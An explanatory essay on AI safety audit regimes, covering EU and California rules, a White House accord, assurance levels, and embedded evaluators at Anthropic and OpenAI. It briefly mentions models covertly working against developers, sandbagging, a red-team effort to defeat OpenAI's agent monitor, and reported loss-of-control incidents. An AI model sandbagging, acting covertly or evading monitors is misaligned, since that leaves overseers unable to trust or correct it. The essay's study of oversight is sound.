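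Disclosure is attractive because it is cheap and doesn't delay a release. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly third-party audits. The senator who wrote it followed the next year with SB 53, which left out the audits.

The EU goes further. Its AI Act imposes safety duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 offers them a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test such a model unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed, or they can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days.

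The second exception is reasonable when there are so few evaluators. But an unsafe developer could exploit it, because a failed search looks much like one the developer didn't want to succeed. The Code asks signatories in this position to allow for the extra uncertainty, but they decide for themselves how much to allow.

The European Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, and it can order a developer to restrict or recall one. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. These powers are substantial, but the Commission usually acts after a model's release.

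A developer can sign the Code or prove its compliance in another way, but both routes lead to the same duties and penalties, so the choice offers no separate reward to safer developers. Meta declined to sign in 2025, citing legal uncertainty. Outsiders can learn little about the safety of its models from that refusal, which mostly reflects its legal judgment.

### Compulsory audits and optional certificates

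If every large developer has to undergo an annual audit, as envisaged in SB 315, taking part reveals nothing about any of them. Telling safe systems from unsafe ones then depends entirely on the power of the tests and the honesty of the auditor. Supporters of compulsory audits can reply that developers often don't know whether their systems are safe, so their choices from a menu would reveal little anyway. Compulsory audits also cover companies that would never volunteer.

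Brundage and colleagues recommend annual or semiannual checks for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. They also recommend a new review after a major release or serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of the system's behavior. Otherwise an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because a developer can add a tool or relax a filter without changing the model.

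SB 813, by contrast, made certification optional. In the version introduced in 2025, California's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits for personal injury and property damage. The bill's scheme is close to the licensing scheme Fathom proposed.

However, legal protection is worth most to the developer that expects to be sued. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a financial bond, that 40% of unsafe systems and 2% of safe ones cause serious harm, and that the harm costs the developer 250. Complete protection would be worth 100 to an unsafe developer and only 5 to a safe one. A safe developer would therefore accept at most one week of deep testing to get it, while an unsafe one would accept up to five. Unlike the bond, the certificate is more attractive to unsafe developers than to safe ones,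 and no length of testing can separate them because an unsafe developer would accept any length that a safe one would.

Test results can help, but only if developers are penalised for failing. If unsafe systems pass the certifier's test 20% of the time, a penalty between 25 and 95 deters their developers from applying but doesn't deter safe developers. If unsafe systems pass 60% of the time, the penalty must exceed 150, which is more than a safe developer would risk for protection worth 5. This calculation is too pessimistic if certified developers also win customers, or if the legal defence is easy to overcome. Still, a bill of this kind needs both a fairly good test and a real penalty for failing it.

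AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, covers auditors instead of developers. As introduced, it would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also collect reports of misconduct. The register could make lenient auditors easier to identify, though it would not improve the tests that auditors run.

### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 agreed to four layers of control. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, these are internal safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves.

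The external auditor therefore reports to a committee of the company it audits. The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems, but the four layers don't include publication, so outsiders may never learn what the auditor found.

The companies that signed the Accord have different records and models but all made the same promise, which is an example of pooling. An unsafe developer would sign as readily as a safe one, since signing requires no immediate action and nobody can enforce the promise. The Accord specifies no consequence for a bad audit result, or even for not hiring an auditor.

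The Accord's supporters want to avoid slowing the industry down. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump praised the executives' "tremendous self-policing". The signatories also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The Accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as a reason for its new assessments.

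Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a June 2026 order had already sought a month of government access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary and compares it with the Biden administration's 2023 testing commitments. A month is about the 20 business days that evaluators say they often need, so the cut may do less damage than it seems, as long as the government has the staff to use the time. The framework is still developer-led, because a company can decline to give access.

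### Four levels of assurance

None of these regimes gives much detail on how thorough an audit should be. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much the auditor has checked and how much it has taken on trust. They stress that the costs in the table are loose estimates. The last column shows when they thought, as of January 2026, each level might be feasible.

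| Level | Duration | Access, in addition to that of lower levels | Estimated cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; versions without any safeguards; samples of training logs and data; records of computing power and incidents; interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
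| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models' internals; full training data; internal safety communications; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

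At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor would notice dangers that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It would miss capabilities that take skill to bring out, and it could not detect deliberate concealment, because it accepts most of what the company tells it. Its conclusions cover only one of the company's systems.

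At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests, which can expose a company that published only its favourable results. The auditor also checks that the model it examined is the one customers use, and looks for sandbagging. It can conclude, for instance, that the company followed its release procedure. It still assumes that the sample is representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it, so it would probably miss a secret training run.

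An AAL-3 auditor watches major decisions as the company makes them and can confirm that there have been no large undisclosed training runs. An audit at this level should catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues say a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes are very high, because someone might have tampered with the monitoring.

AAL-4 is meant for that sceptic. Auditors would test samples of hardware for tampering, inspect sites without warning and offer rewards to whistleblowers, so they could detect even fairly small hidden training runs. The paper compares AAL-4 with the verification of arms control treaties and suggests it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China. An entirely new method of evasion could still fool auditors.

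The paper recommends at least an AAL-1 audit for any frontier system, and wants the leading companies to move up to AAL-2 soon.

### Whether the levels work as a menu

A scale like this could become a menu of tests if developers chose their own level and the levels led to different consequences. The fees wouldn't separate developers with safe systems from those with unsafe ones, since a million dollars is little to any frontier developer. The separation would have to come from the risk that a deeper audit finds a problem.

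Suppose that safe systems pass either of the first two levels 95% of the time, while unsafe ones pass AAL-1 60% of the time and AAL-2 20% of the time. (These rates are invented.) As before, full clearance is worth 100 to a developer and restricted release 20. Leaving out the fees, developers can expect the following:

| Consequences | Safe developer: AAL-1 / AAL-2 | Unsafe developer: AAL-1 / AAL-2 | Result |
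|---|---|---|---|
| Passing either level brings full clearance | 95 / 95 | 60 / 20 | Both choose AAL-1, because it is cheaper |
| AAL-1 brings restricted release, AAL-2 full clearance | 19 / 95 | 12 / 20 | Both choose AAL-2 |
| The same, with a penalty of 20 for failing AAL-2 | 19 / 94 | 12 / 4 | Safe chooses AAL-2, unsafe chooses AAL-1 |

Different rewards aren't enough in this example. The unsafe developer would risk the deeper audit rather than accept a restricted release, unless the penalty for failing is more than 10. Making restricted release worth more than 33 would also lead the developer to choose it, but more people would then use the unsafe systems.

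The levels don't have such consequences at present, and their designers didn't intend them to sort developers. Brundage and colleagues want the required depth to depend on how advanced and risky a company's systems are. If an outside body assigns levels on that basis, the developer makes no choice that could reveal information. Assigning levels may still be sensible, because the maker of the most dangerous system shouldn't be allowed the lightest check just because choosing it would be revealing.

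Some of the paper's other recommendations could supply the missing rewards, though. It proposes that governments require audits when they buy AI, with stricter requirements for fields such as health and defence. Insurers could also charge less for systems with a deeper audit. A developer that stayed at AAL-1 would then lose some business, and customers could ask why. Its reason might still be that it has valuable secrets or too few engineers to spare, rather than that its system is unsafe.

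### What embedded evaluators may see at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a less intensive pilot from early 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

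In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon promised the same kind of access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as they negotiated the details. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

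The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have staff watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second would protect secrets, but because there are so few qualified evaluators, it would also make companies much harder to compare.

Anthropic published the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these in public without revealing what was redacted.

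These terms fall between AAL-2 and AAL-3. METR sees far more than an ordinary evaluator but can't examine everything, and AAL-3 also requires several years of access and more than one accredited auditor.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company doesn't publish all the evidence itself. Some of it would help malicious users, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can study this material and publish only its conclusions and whatever evidence is safe to share.

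Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the first have a narrow task and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third. Under this system, which Anthropic designed, the company that would normally be audited sorts its auditors. Starting new evaluators on the lowest tier protects Anthropic's secrets from careless ones. But Anthropic also decides who moves up, which gives evaluators a reason to be agreeable.

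### OpenAI's narrower pilot

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* appeared on 16 November and named four assessors. Each has a different task:

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it may talk to |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring | The first part covers a single training run |
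| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Access only to approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has six people for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

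Critics think this falls well short of what Sam Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may discourage employees from reporting problems.

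OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and the company gives them some material that outsiders rarely see, including source code, training data and unreleased models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems fair. The pilot is a useful set of investigations, but calling it employee-level access would be misleading.

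Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But one term worth copying lets Apollo say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo may also explain the effect of redactions.

This addresses the problem Dye identified, that a developer with bad evidence can pass for one with none. Readers now learn that some evidence exists and that the developer chose not to confirm it, and they can draw their own conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go further and assume the worst when a developer refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already may. Both approaches work only for evidence that the auditor knows about.

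Before any of these pledges, an expert group convened by California's governor recommended in June 2025 that the state encourage third-party assessment and give good-faith researchers legal protection. This protection matters most for researchers a company hasn't invited. They have much less access than METR, but the company doesn't choose them.

### Whether embedding evaluators is a costly signal

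The September pledges were easy to make. In CSET's terms they tied the companies' hands, so a company would suffer only if it broke its word. OpenAI delivered less than Altman had promised and got bad publicity for it, but it also got credit for opening up. An unsafe developer could have made the same pledge, planning to deliver less than it promised.

Giving evaluators access, by contrast, takes up staff time, exposes secrets and may produce embarrassing findings. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. An unsafe developer should expect more findings of this kind, so continuing to give access could meet the cost condition.

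Lawsuits may increase the difference between what safe and unsafe companies have to fear from an audit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A company with many unreported incidents now has more to fear from an outsider reading its records, so its lawyers have a reason to restrict what the outsider can see.

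Restrictions weaken the signal because they save an unsafe developer more than a safe one. In the running example, five weeks of deep testing separate the two types and leave a safe developer with 75. Suppose that choosing the staff and documents reduces the weekly cost from 5 to 4 for a safe developer and from 20 to 8 for an unsafe one. Deterring the unsafe developer would then take 12.5 weeks and leave the safe one with only 50. A safe company that insists on tight restrictions makes it harder for outsiders to recognise that it is safe, though it may still think protecting its trade secrets matters more.

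Even if evaluators have full access, the example works only if companies get a reward that depends on taking part. The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced cover access and publication, but don't make a release depend on what the evaluators find. The companies may gain customers or political goodwill, but a rival that never admits an evaluator can release its model just as soon. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will directly fund its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Readers have reason to give a favourable report from such an evaluator less weight than one from METR.
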